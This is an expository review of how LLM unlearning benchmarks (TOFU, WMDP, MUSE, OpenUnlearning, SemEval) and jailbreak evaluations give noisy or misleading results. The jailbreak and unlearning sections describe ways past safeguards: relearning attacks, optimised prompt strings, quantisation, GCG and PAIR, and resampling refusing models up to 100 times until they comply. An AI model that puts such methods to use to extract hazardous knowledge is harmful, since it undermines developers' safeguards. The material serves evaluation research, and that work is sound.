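Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 in an online collection. They found that 82% tested their methods with a forget set and a retain set. Almost half used at least one of the top five benchmarks: TOFU, WMDP, Who's Harry Potter, a text-extraction challenge called TDEC, and PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31%. Papers that used these five benchmarks received over 80% of the citations to the surveyed papers. Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that the collection may reflect its curator's interests, but TOFU at least has stayed popular. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models.

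Unlearning papers share tests more often than papers on erasure in image generators do, but their results are still hard to compare. Slightly more than half of the surveyed papers used none of the five popular benchmarks, and any two papers that did may not have used the same one.

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, first released in 2025 and due to appear at a conference in February 2027) lists the benchmarks on which twelve methods were originally tested. Seven methods had results on WMDP and four on TOFU, but only one had results on both, and two had results on neither. NPO and RMU, now among the most common baselines, had no benchmark in common, so readers could not tell from the original papers which worked better, even though each had been tested on one of the field's two favourite benchmarks.

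Researchers also change the benchmarks they share. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) runs TOFU but sets aside 400 questions on material to be kept and doesn't use them during unlearning. This is sensible because a company could not go through everything its model should remember each time it removed something. But knowledge is usually harder to preserve when it isn't used during unlearning, so the scores may not be comparable with those from the original setup.

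### Harmless changes to the questions

The survey was background for experiments in which Thaker and colleagues altered popular benchmarks. They used only plain English questions on the benchmark's own subject, which even a well-meaning user might ask. They didn't use jailbreaks, strings of odd characters or further training.

On TOFU, they joined two existing questions into one prompt, the first about a forgotten author and the second about a remembered one. A model that had never seen the forgotten author invented an answer to the first question and answered the second correctly. They then tested three unlearning methods:

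- Preference optimisation trains the model to say that it doesn't know. In the published example, the model refused the whole prompt, including the question it should have answered.
- ECO uses a classifier to detect questions about forgotten material and corrupts them before they reach the model. In the same example, the classifier missed the forgotten author and the model answered both questions correctly.
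- Gradient ascent gave almost the same quality of answers about remembered authors in both settings, but its answers were worse to begin with.

Across all the paired questions, preference optimisation and ECO both did much worse on questions about the remembered authors than when those questions were asked alone, mostly because they treated the entire prompt as forbidden. Gradient ascent was the most stable of the three, though it looks weaker on the standard test.

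The change to WMDP was even smaller. In questions about ordinary knowledge, Thaker and colleagues replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", the virus that causes COVID-19. They dropped questions containing "not" or "except", where the new option might have been right. The original model generally did slightly better, presumably because the wrong option was now easier to rule out. But after unlearning with RMU, accuracy fell by 28% across MMLU and by nearly 30% on college biology, which left it close to guessing. A version of RMU with extra training against attacks did worse than guessing in every category tested.

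The WMDP experiment showed that the usual score for retained knowledge was too favourable, because a single word associated with the forget set could disrupt the model's answer to an unrelated question. It didn't recover any dangerous knowledge. ECO's answer to the paired TOFU prompt is evidence of the other kind of failure, in which the model outputs information it has supposedly forgotten. The experiments cover only a few methods, so they show that such failures occur but not how common they are.

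### High scores without forgetting

Researchers can also fit their methods to a fixed set of questions. Every question and answer pair in TOFU contains the author's full name, so Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter that searches for the names of authors the model was supposed to forget and replaces the model's output with a refusal. The model itself forgot nothing, but the filter blocked all questions about those authors in the two smaller tasks and 99.7% in the largest, and it never blocked a question about an author the model was supposed to remember.

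The filter does not quite beat TOFU. Its scores count refusals and correct answers, while TOFU's official measure requires the model to resemble one that was never trained on the authors, and a model that gives a fixed refusal does not. The filter's result works better as an argument against replacing the official measure with a simple count of blocked answers.

ECO's result on WMDP is more troubling because the flaw was unintentional. ECO's designers trained its classifier on the benchmark's questions instead of the documents supplied for unlearning. The standard testing software begins each question with a line naming its subject, and the word "college" often appears in the names of subjects to be kept but not in those of hazardous ones. The classifier had learned to rely on that word. When Thaker and colleagues removed the opening line, its accuracy dropped from 100% to 37%, which is worse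 than guessing between two classes. They tested ECO as described in the first version of its paper.

They also trained a simple classifier. When they trained it on the supplied documents, it did no better than chance on the questions, since scientific articles look nothing like multiple-choice tests. When they trained it on half of the questions, it reduced biology accuracy on the other half to 31.7%, compared with a published 31.2% for RMU on the full set. A filter can be a good safeguard in practice, but this result depends on training on questions in the same format as the test.

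The benchmark papers warned about some of these problems. Li, Pan and colleagues wrote that relying on WMDP alone could give "a false sense of model safety", and that multiple-choice questions don't show whether a model would help someone plan an attack. They also reported that further training restored an unlearned model's cybersecurity score. Maini and colleagues had a section on what TOFU leaves out, and the Harry Potter paper warned that its tests might miss cleverer ways of extracting information. Yet Thaker and colleagues identify four papers that measured unlearning only on WMDP, and report that most papers using these benchmarks uncritically cite them as evidence of success.

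### Tests that teach the answer

Many researchers test unlearning methods harder by training the unlearned model a little more, or by searching automatically for a prompt that brings the knowledge back. If the score recovers, they conclude that the model had the knowledge all along. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that this doesn't always follow, because the test itself may have supplied the knowledge.

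Three of the paper's eight authors had helped create TOFU, and the paper's first experiment exposed a flaw in it. The team wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each of TOFU's 200 fictional authors and used Phi-1.5, a model released before those authors were invented. Training the model on some of the questions significantly improved its accuracy on the rest. Since it had never learned the facts, it could not have been recovering them and must have picked up patterns that the invented biographies and their questions share. A similar improvement in an unlearned model would look like failed unlearning.

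Prompts can also carry information. Łucki and colleagues had found a string of 100 tokens that raised an unlearned model's biology score on WMDP to nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues compare the size of that string with the information needed to get that many answers right. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens and fewer than 1,300 questions of four options each, they estimate

$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}, \qquad 1{,}300 \times \log_2 4 \times 0.55 \approx 1{,}430 \text{ bits}$$

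The string is long enough, in principle, to contain the answers. But Łucki and colleagues optimised it on fewer than ten questions, which could hardly have supplied the answers to more than a thousand others.

To test the idea, Feng and colleagues trained a small model on the WMDP biology questions until it had memorised them, then used that model to optimise a string on seven of the questions. When they gave the string to the original model, which hadn't memorised the questions, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They read this as evidence that a prompt can inject knowledge, though the string may have made the model better at using what it already knew. Either way, this model had never been through unlearning, so a higher score after a prompt attack isn't enough to prove that unlearning failed.

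The objection is much weaker for some other attacks. Łucki and colleagues also trained an RMU model on just five examples from the material it was meant to keep, and its biology score rose from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the 64.4% it scored before unlearning. Five examples can't teach a model the answers to hundreds of biology questions, so RMU had most likely made the knowledge hard to reach without removing it.

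Measured accuracy also depends on how the tester reads the answer. The tester can check which letter, A to D, the model gives the highest probability, do the same with the answer texts, or let the model write its answer. With an optimised string in front of the questions, Feng and colleagues measured accuracy at 53.9% by letter and 26.3% by written answer. The string evidently helped the model choose among options much more than it helped it state the facts.

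Feng and colleagues then searched for the shortest added text that would make three models give correct answers: the original, one unlearned with NPO and one with RMU. When the models only had to prefer the right letter among the four, both methods made the answers slightly harder to extract. When the letter had to be more likely than any other token, both made them much harder to extract. When the models had to write the answer, RMU still made extraction harder in biology and cybersecurity, but NPO tended to make it easier than in the original model. The verdict on NPO therefore depends on which test is used. One good counterexample is enough to make their point, though they acknowledge that the experiments used few methods and only academic test sets.

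### Choosing a letter and writing an answer

Fan and colleagues compared chosen and written answers more widely. They applied their twelve methods to one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to make it forget the biology part of WMDP. For all seven methods previously tested on WMDP, researchers had measured forgetting there with multiple-choice questions. Fan and colleagues added a test in which the model writes its own answer and a second model checks whether that answer implies the correct one.

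NPO and RMU look equally good on multiple choice, with 28% and 27% of answers correct. In the written test, one judge found a recoverable correct answer in 2% of NPO's responses, 16% of RMU's and 70% of the original model's. Two other judges gave different percentages but ranked the three models in the same order.

NPO's written output had largely broken down, so its results don't show that it forgets better. In the published example, it answered a question about viruses by repeating a meaningless string. RMU also failed to give a sensible answer to that question, but across the wider tests it was much better than NPO at following instructions and solving maths problems. It also scored 60% on MMLU, against 46% for NPO. The probabilities behind the multiple-choice answers fit this pattern, as NPO had pushed all four letters down to similarly low values, whereas RMU had mainly changed their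 order. When Fan and colleagues averaged the methods' ranks for forgetting and for retained ability in both formats, RMU offered the best balance.

Methods that teach a model to decline to answer are at a disadvantage on multiple-choice tests. The standard test counts whichever of the four letters the model rates most likely as its answer, so the model can't say that it doesn't know. One such method, DPO, scored poorly on forgetting by this measure. Its written responses revealed the correct answer 24% of the time, still worse than RMU, but it followed instructions and solved maths problems about as well as the original model. On MMLU alone, DPO had shown no clear advantage over methods like NPO.

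Relearning results depend on the training material. Without special protection, NPO and similar methods resisted further training on the forgotten subject better than RMU did. After training on unrelated tasks such as school maths, NPO's multiple-choice score recovered more than RMU's. Feng and colleagues' objection applies to the first test, because Fan and colleagues trained the models for 100 steps on the forget set itself, which could have taught them some of the material again. Maths problems contain no virology, so recovery after training on them is better evidence that the knowledge had survived.

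The choice of benchmark can also determine whether an attack seems to recover forgotten knowledge. Developers often compress a model by storing its weights with less precision. When Fan and colleagues compressed an NPO model to 4 bits per weight, its score on MUSE questions about the forgotten Harry Potter books rose from 2.1 to 30.3. On WMDP, the same compression left NPO's score unchanged at 28%.

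Some new work still relies on the older format. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) proposes a method called UUE and tests it by measuring accuracy on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions, with MMLU as the measure of retained knowledge. On both models tested, UUE scores lower than RMU on the hazardous questions and slightly higher on MMLU. Those scores alone can't show whether UUE would keep its lead if the models had to write their answers.

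## Did common software and competitions make unlearning results comparable?

To compare unlearning methods that have never been through the same test, someone has to run them side by side. Researchers have tried to do this with shared software, which runs many methods on the same benchmarks, and with competitions, in which entrants submit methods and the organisers control the test. Both remove accidental differences between papers, but the rankings still depend on how the programmers or organisers combine the scores.

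### One library for three benchmarks

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) describes how scattered the code had been. RMU came with code only for WMDP, and a method called UNDIAL had none for TOFU, MUSE or WMDP. NPO had different formulations for TOFU and MUSE, so the same name referred to two slightly different methods. MUSE's privacy attack was not available for TOFU.

Their library, also called OpenUnlearning, came out in March 2025. It combines the three benchmarks with nine methods, 16 metrics and three kinds of stress test. A researcher writes the code for a new method once, puts the settings in a configuration file, and can then run the method on all three benchmarks. A TOFU experiment takes about 15 minutes with the smallest model, which has a billion parameters. The team also published more than 450 trained models so others can check a metric without training anything.

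Unifying the benchmarks also meant changing them. TOFU had tested models on the same questions it used for training, so Dorna and colleagues reworded the questions for their experiments. They supplied newer models and redefined the truth ratio as

$$\text{truth ratio} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + P(\text{wrong})}$$

If the correct answer is four times as likely as a wrong one, the ratio is 0.8 instead of 0.25. A higher value now indicates more knowledge in the model. Three of TOFU's five creators worked on the library, so the change has some authority, but readers have to check which version of the "truth ratio" a paper uses.

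### Testing the metrics themselves

With 16 metrics to choose from, a researcher could report only those on which a new method scores well. Dorna and colleagues therefore ran a meta-evaluation, testing 12 metrics on models whose true state they knew.

They first tested whether a metric can tell a model that has the knowledge from one that doesn't, which they call faithfulness. They trained 30 models on facts about 20 of TOFU's invented authors and another 30 without those facts. The informed models were trained on the original questions and answers, reworded answers, or biographies. The uninformed models were trained on nothing about the 20 authors, wrong answers to the same questions, or biographies of unrelated celebrities. Each group combined its three kinds of data with five learning rates and two lengths of training. The wrong answers and unrelated biographies are useful controls because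 a metric that measured only the style of the text would give these models high scores too.

Faithfulness is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here equals the chance that a randomly chosen informed model scores higher than a randomly chosen uninformed one. ROUGE, the usual measure of word overlap between a model's answer and the correct one, has an AUC of 0.79, so it puts about 190 of the 900 pairs in the wrong order. Extraction Strength has an AUC of 0.92 and gets about 70 wrong. To compute Extraction Strength, the tester gives the model more and more of the correct answer until the model can complete the rest exactly. If the model needs the first three of ten tokens, the score is 0.7.

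The team then tested robustness on roughly 400 models produced by eight unlearning methods. For each metric, they kept only models that had apparently forgotten the facts according to that metric and had lost no more than 20% of their general usefulness. They then did two things to these models and measured the change in the knowledge score $m$:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\Delta m_{\text{never trained}}}{\Delta m_{\text{unlearned}}},\, 1\right), \qquad Q = \min\left(\frac{m_{\text{before}}}{m_{\text{after}}},\, 1\right)$$

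$R$ measures relearning. The team trained each unlearned model for one pass over the forgotten material and did the same with a model that had never seen it. If the score rises by 0.4 in the unlearned model and by 0.2 in the other, $R$ is 0.5, which suggests that the unlearned model still had some knowledge that the metric did not detect. This comparison largely answers Feng and colleagues' objection to relearning tests, because the same training would also teach the answers to the model that had never seen the material.

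$Q$ covers quantisation, the compression of a model's weights to 4 bits. Compression adds no facts, so if the knowledge score goes up afterwards, it was too low before. (The printed formula evidently swaps the labels for "before" and "after", since it would otherwise reward the rise it is meant to penalise.)

Harmonic means combine the results. The harmonic mean of two numbers, $2xy/(x+y)$, stays close to the lower one, so a metric can't make up for a serious weakness with a strength elsewhere. Extraction Strength scores 0.95 for quantisation and 0.68 for relearning, and its faithfulness is 0.92:

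$$\frac{2 \times 0.95 \times 0.68}{0.95 + 0.68} \approx 0.79, \qquad \frac{2 \times 0.92 \times 0.79}{0.92 + 0.79} \approx 0.85$$

That is the best overall score of the 12. These are some of the others:

| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantisation | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction Strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact Memorization (share of tokens predicted correctly) | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
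| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Min-K% (a privacy attack) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

The truth ratio and the probability of a reworded answer have the same overall score but nearly opposite strengths. The truth ratio is the best of the 12 metrics at distinguishing informed models from uninformed ones, but many models that pass it relearn the facts suspiciously fast. The probability of a reworded answer is almost perfectly robust to relearning, but it ranks 29% of the pairs of informed and uninformed models in the wrong order. Privacy attacks like the one in MUSE separate the two groups well, but their results often change after simple compression of the model.

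These results come from one small model and one set of fictional authors. Each metric was also tested on a somewhat different set of unlearned models, because its own cut-off determined which models counted as having forgotten. Still, the gap between Extraction Strength (0.85) and ROUGE (0.70) is a reason to distrust papers that rely on word overlap alone.

### One set of scores, several rankings

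Dorna and colleagues then compared eight methods on TOFU, giving each three scores from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The forgetting score combines the four best metrics of knowledge, reversed so that less knowledge gives a higher score. The privacy score measures how closely the model resembles one that never saw the forgotten authors when an attacker tries to work out what was in its training data. The utility score covers general usefulness and fluent writing. The main ranking uses the harmonic mean of the three scores, and a second ranking in an appendix omits privacy. The column of ordinary averages below was calculated from the published scores and does not appear in the paper.

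| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Harmonic mean | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 (1st) | 0.65 (1st) | 0.49 (6th) |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 (joint 4th) | 0.55 (3rd) | 0.76 (2nd) |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 (8th) | 0.59 (2nd) | 0.87 (1st) |
| Never trained on the authors | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.47 |

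GradDiff, which reverses training on the forget set while continuing ordinary training on the retain set, can come first, second or last. Its privacy score is so close to zero that it determines the harmonic mean almost alone:

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{0.97} + \frac{1}{0.003} + \frac{1}{0.79}} \approx 0.009$$

In an ordinary average, the high forgetting score makes up for this. SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, comes first under both rules that include privacy but drops to sixth of eight when privacy is left out. Everyone used the same code, data and models, so none of these changes comes from differences between protocols in the usual sense.

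A sensible rule should rank the model that unlearning tries to imitate (bottom row) first, and both rules that include privacy do. Without privacy, the harmonic mean of that model's two remaining scores is 0.47, lower than six of the eight methods. (The appendix prints 0.58, apparently carried over from the main ranking.) A ranking without privacy therefore favors methods that forget too much. But this check doesn't help us choose between the harmonic mean and the ordinary average. A company deleting a customer's records might reasonably reject any method with a privacy score of 0.003, while one removing instructions for a weapon might not care whether outsiders can tell that it removed something.

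The tuning also put GradDiff at a disadvantage. The team tried 27 settings for each method and picked the best by forgetting and utility, because a developer would not normally have the retrained model that the privacy score requires. These were the criteria of the appendix ranking, but the main ranking also counted privacy. A gentler version of GradDiff might have forgotten less and earned a much better privacy score. The comparison was also not entirely neutral, since Dorna and Mekala had helped develop AltPO, although AltPO did not do especially well in the main ranking.

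### Competitions with a hidden test

Competitions deal with a different problem: researchers can adjust a method until it does well on a test they can see. In autumn 2023, researchers from Google and several universities ran the first unlearning competition at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. In its scenario, a classifier had learned to estimate people's ages from photographs of their faces, and some of those people wanted their data deleted. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of teams at nearly 1,200 in its summary and at 1,121 in its detailed statistics.

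Entrants submitted code without seeing the photographs or the trained models, and the organisers kept the details of their attacks secret. A public leaderboard showed scores during the contest. For the final ranking, the organisers made a new split of the data into people to forget and people to keep, so that nobody could win by fitting a method to one split.

The scoring followed the strictest idea of forgetting, resemblance to a retrained model. The organisers ran each entry 512 times and compared the results with 512 models trained without the people to be forgotten. For every forgotten photograph, they looked for a simple rule, based on the models' confidence in the right age group, that could tell unlearned models from retrained ones. If FPR and FNR are the rule's two error rates and $\delta$ is a small constant, the photograph's score is

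$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \max\left\{\log\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{FNR}},\ \log\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FNR}}{\mathrm{FPR}}\right\}$$

A lower $\hat{\varepsilon}$ is better for the entrant. It is about 1.1 if the best rule is wrong a quarter of the time in both directions, and about 2.2 if the rule is wrong only a tenth of the time. The points for a photograph halve with each step of 0.5, so the second case earns a quarter as many as the first. The organisers averaged the points and lowered the result if the model had become less accurate than a retrained one on the remaining people or on new photographs. They also set a time limit of roughly a fifth of the retraining time.

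Triantafillou and colleagues later repeated the evaluation of seven leading entries in several ways. The most rigorous version trains new models for each of 20 repetitions, which means more than 20,000 retrained models at their usual setting of 1,024 per repetition. Versions that reuse models need less compute and gave almost the same ranking, except for the one that needs the least, in which every unlearned model starts from the same trained model. That version, which the competition itself had used, underestimated how well an entry called Fanchuan forgot.

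Several leading entries beat five published methods, even after the organisers had tuned the published methods directly on the competition's score. But the entrants had spent up to eleven weeks improving that score, while the designers of the older methods had not. Triantafillou and colleagues then retested the entries and the published methods on a dataset of handwritten characters, with only light tuning. Some leading entries stayed ahead of the published methods and others fell behind. For one entry, Fanchuan, the team found no settings that worked in the range it searched. The competition's hidden test had kept entrants from fitting their methods to particular photographs, but entrants could still fit their methods to the metric and the type of data.

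This kind of scoring is impractical for a large language model because it would require repeating the model's full training hundreds of times. *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), the organisers' paper on a later contest for language models, gives that reason for not using it. The contest was part of SemEval, a yearly series of competitions in language processing, and used models with one billion and seven billion parameters. An entrant's report, *iShumei-Chinchunmei at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), lists the material to be forgotten as invented stories and other creative documents, invented biographies with personal details, and real documents from the model's training data. The organisers ranked entries by combining measures of forgetting, privacy and general ability, and Dorna and colleagues adopted the procedure for their own main ranking.

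A paper that reported only the score on the unlearning tasks could have presented two of the entries as close to perfect. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) reports a task score of 0.944 for the entry that came second of 26, but an overall score of only 0.487. *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) reports a higher task score, 0.964, for a seven-billion-parameter model whose MMLU score fell by 46%. The organisers found that most entries struggled to remove the information completely and keep the model useful. The ZJUKLAB team also argued that privacy attacks and word overlap were not enough to establish successful unlearning.

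### Do the best metrics stay the best?

If Extraction Strength and the truth ratio are good metrics in general, they should also do well on other models and data. In October 2026, Chen, He and colleagues repeated the meta-evaluation in *OPEN-MMUNLEARNING* for models that take both images and text. They followed the OpenUnlearning procedure closely, with informed and uninformed models and the same two stress tests. For data, they used MLLMU-Bench, a benchmark of invented people with portraits.

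The best of their 13 metrics was BLEU, an old measure of word overlap from machine translation, with an overall score of 0.95. ROUGE came second. But Dorna and colleagues had not tested BLEU, and Chen and colleagues did not test Extraction Strength or Exact Memorization, so neither study's winner has faced the other's. Seven metrics appear in both, including these four:

| Metric | Faithfulness: text, then images and text | Relearning: text, then images and text | Overall: text, then images and text |
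|---|---|---|---|
| Truth ratio | 0.95, 0.81 | 0.43, 0.99 | 0.73, 0.90 |
| Answer probability | 0.82, 0.92 | 0.70, 0.79 | 0.72, 0.89 |
| ROUGE | 0.79, 0.87 | 0.48, 0.96 | 0.70, 0.92 |
| Min-K%++ (a privacy attack) | 0.81, 0.59 | 0.40, 0.30 | 0.61, 0.49 |

Among the seven metrics, ROUGE rises from fourth in the first study to first in the second. The truth ratio and answer probability stay near the top, and Min-K%++ is last in both. It seems safe to avoid Min-K%++, but too early to recommend one metric for every setting. The model, the data and the form of the questions all changed between the studies, so it is unclear which change helped ROUGE.

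Chen and colleagues also ranked ten unlearning methods, but by ordinary averages of forgetting, utility and robustness to attack. GradDiff, which came last in the earlier study, tied for first with a score of 0.647. Harmonic means would put it fifth, although third and fifth place differ by only about 0.004. The team acknowledges that the ranking depends on the averaging rule. Their forgetting score does not include BLEU, the metric they had found most reliable.

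The reference models show a more basic problem, which is that much of the forgetting score could not detect a loss of knowledge. Three methods scored higher than the model that had never seen the people to be forgotten, which got 0.638. The original model, which had not unlearned anything, got 0.622, only 0.025 less than the winners. It had learned something about these people, because its probability of giving the correct answer was about twice that of the model that had never seen them (0.50 against 0.25). But it had apparently learned little that multiple-choice questions could detect. It answered 38.8% of those about the people to be forgotten correctly, compared with 36.7% for the model that had never seen them.

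In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) propose checking for this before unlearning begins. MLLMU-Bench failed the check under their own training settings. They also found that another popular question set, MMBench, has 4,377 entries but only 1,175 different questions, so after a random split, about half of the questions to be forgotten also appear among those to be kept. Two coding errors they introduced on purpose removed most of the memorisation they wanted to study, yet training finished normally. Somebody is more likely to notice such an error in shared software, but until then it affects the results of everyone who uses it.

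After fixing these problems, Khan and colleagues examined 234 unlearned models. As long as a model still did well on the retain set, lower accuracy on the forget set usually meant that it was closer to the retrained model. With very strong updates, this measure ranked the methods in the opposite order, so a common test with one fixed learning rate could rank the wrong method first. The success of a privacy attack was almost unrelated to a model's distance from the retrained one (correlation −0.14, confidence interval including zero), yet both OpenUnlearning and its multimodal successor include such attacks in their overall scores.

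### Who uses OpenUnlearning in 2026?

The official pages of TOFU and MUSE now direct users to OpenUnlearning, and by the time of the 2025 paper people had downloaded its models more than 20,000 times. Downloads don't show how many published results depend on the library. At least five papers from May to November 2026 report results that depend on it, but these don't show what share of the field uses it.

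Four papers from 2026 show how researchers use OpenUnlearning. *BLADE* runs all its methods inside the library so that they share the same data processing and computing budget, then adds a language model as a judge because word overlap can miss a paraphrased secret. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* tests six methods from a common starting model and adds an attack in which a second language model keeps revising its prompts. *Forget What Comes Next* takes its TOFU model from OpenUnlearning but tests WMDP knowledge with rephrased questions that it kept out of training. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* uses the library for its whole pipeline. For MUSE, it follows the library's advice to train the model on questions and answers before unlearning, so it starts from a different model than the one released with MUSE.

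These papers have much more in common with one another than the image-erasure papers of the same year do. A reader can expect the same version of NPO in each, which was not true before 2025. But each of the first three also has its own test, whose scores can't be compared across papers. The convenience of the library may also limit which methods are compared. *Less is More* (2026) compares its method only with those already in the library, to avoid differences in implementation, so a strong method that nobody has added yet goes untested.

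Other researchers still work from the original benchmarks. *EvoMU* (2026) follows an earlier paper's settings for TOFU, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* uses the two models released with TOFU in 2024, Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B. OpenUnlearning's TOFU models come from the newer Llama 3 family, so a score for "forget quality on TOFU" in a paper from November 2026 can still come from either generation of models.

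## Why do jailbreak studies report different success rates for the same attack?

Two teams can run the same jailbreak attack on the same model and still use different prompts, software settings, numbers of attempts and judges. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) examine these steps in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, a position paper published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They argue that noise and bias enter at every step, which sometimes makes it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly.

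### Which prompts, and how many?

The usual public test sets contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and many researchers use only part of one. Beyer and colleagues cite papers that used 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts, often with little or no explanation of how the researchers chose them. Members of their team had worked on the paper that used 40 prompts and on one of the papers that used 100.

Researchers who test on a small subset of prompts mostly do so to save computing time. GCG, one of the most widely used automated attacks, runs the model 256,000 times for each prompt at its default settings. But using a small subset means that other researchers have to rerun every older method on their own prompts before they can compare anything.

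The source of the prompts can matter as much as their number. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, breaks down results on JailbreakBench, a shared set of 100 requests, by where the requests came from. These are the success rates of two attacks on Vicuna, an open chat model:

| Attack | Requests written for JailbreakBench | Requests from AdvBench | Requests from HarmBench and a related contest |
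|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 58% | 83% | 81% |
| GCG | 80% | 83% | 78% |

A team that tested only on AdvBench, an older prompt set, would conclude that the two attacks are equally strong, although GCG leads by 22 percentage points on the new requests. Each group of prompts is small, so the exact gap is uncertain.

Some prompts in these collections aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 prompts from a large comparison of jailbreak methods and found requests such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts on political activities, they judged that only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the model answered it, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. The comparison reported a success rate above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented this as a failure to enforce the policy. Much of that rate may come from the models answering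 ordinary questions.

Even a perfect set of prompts is only a sample of what people might ask. For an attack that succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, Beyer and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval of 41.7% to 58.3%, so the true rate for prompts of this kind could plausibly be anywhere in a range of almost 17 points.

Comparisons are harder still, because both numbers are uncertain. Suppose attackers break one defence on 50% of 150 prompts and another on 40% of a separate 150. The standard error of the difference, and the difference measured in standard errors, are

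$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{150} + \frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{150}} \approx 0.057, \qquad z = \frac{0.50 - 0.40}{0.057} \approx 1.75$$

The usual threshold is 1.96. If the two defences were equally good, a gap of at least this size would turn up about 8% of the time. A team would need about 385 prompts per defence to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size, which is more than many papers use.

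Researchers can learn more from a small set of prompts by testing both defences on the same ones and publishing the result for each prompt. Suppose both defences fail on the same 55 prompts, only the first fails on another 20, and only the second fails on another 5. The totals are again 75 and 60 failures out of 150, but the results differ on just 25 prompts, 20 of which favour the second defence, and the difference between the totals is 3 standard errors. If the defences had failed together on only 30 prompts, with 45 and 30 separate failures, the totals would be the same but the difference would be 1.73 standard errors. Readers can't distinguish these cases using only the two percentages.

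Beyer and colleagues found that papers rarely report uncertainty, but some recent ones do. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which proposes a defence for long conversations, gives a 95% interval for every result in its main table, based on 3,738 test dialogues in five sets. It also notes that one result has a wider interval than neighbouring results because it is based on only 300 dialogues.

### Settings that change the result

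Beyer and colleagues tested how much small technical choices matter by running GCG against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, on the first 100 prompts from HarmBench. They changed one or two settings at a time, using only settings that a researcher might choose in good faith.

| Setting | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Meta's recommended message format and a strict check on the attack's text | 77% |
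| Default format of a popular software library | 85% |
| A standard check instead of the strict one | 78% |
| A looser check | 73% |
| Model weights compressed to 8 bits | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

A system message contains standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation begins. A team that left it out would report that GCG usually fails against this model, while a team that kept it would report a success rate anywhere from 71% to 85%.

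With 100 prompts, the 95% interval around 77% extends about 8 points in each direction. Sampling error could therefore explain several of the smaller differences in this table, but it is very unlikely to explain the drop to 47%.

Some mistakes that change an attack's measured success rate are very hard to notice. Llama 2 begins each answer with a space character that disappears when software converts the output to readable text. GCG's success rate after 250 steps was 91% when the attack software accounted for this character and 63% when it didn't. The program ran normally in both cases, so a researcher would have had little reason to suspect a mistake.

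When a company runs a model on its own servers, the model may change between studies. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, GCG's success rate on OpenAI's GPT models fell to about 5% after the JailbreakBench team published its attack prompts, probably because OpenAI had patched the models. A later team could follow the original procedure exactly and still get a much lower success rate. The JailbreakBench leaderboard therefore records the date of each evaluation.

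### One attempt or several hundred?

A chat model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and comply the next time. In many safety tests, researchers instead have the model always pick the most likely next token, which makes results easier to repeat. Beyer and colleagues warn that this can also make a model look safer than it is, because ordinary users get the partly random responses.

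When a model's answers to the same request vary, an attack's success rate depends on how many attempts it gets. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper that reported an 89% success rate for its own method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for GCG on the same model. Generation Exploitation could draw on 392 answers per request and counted as successful if the best of them succeeded, while GCG got only one answer. With that many tries, even an attack that rarely works on a single try would usually succeed at least once, so the two percentages don't show which method is better.

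Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how often repeated attempts succeed without any jailbreak. They sent each of the 160 prompts from the large comparison to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, unchanged, with the model set to give highly random answers. For 83% of the prompts, at least one answer counted as a success. In the original comparison, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on this model with about 50 attempts per prompt, and most scored below 60%. The judges weren't identical, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, if a method does no better than repeating the original prompt, its success rate isn't evidence that its changes to the prompt help.

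In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tried something similar with several judges. They sent Llama 2 7B Chat each of 50 AdvBench requests 100 times, using the same wording and the default randomness setting in Ollama, a popular program for running models. For comparison, the table includes their results for a single answer to each request.

| Judge | Success with one answer | Success with 100 answers |
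|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 0% | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B following written scoring rules | 0% | 50% |
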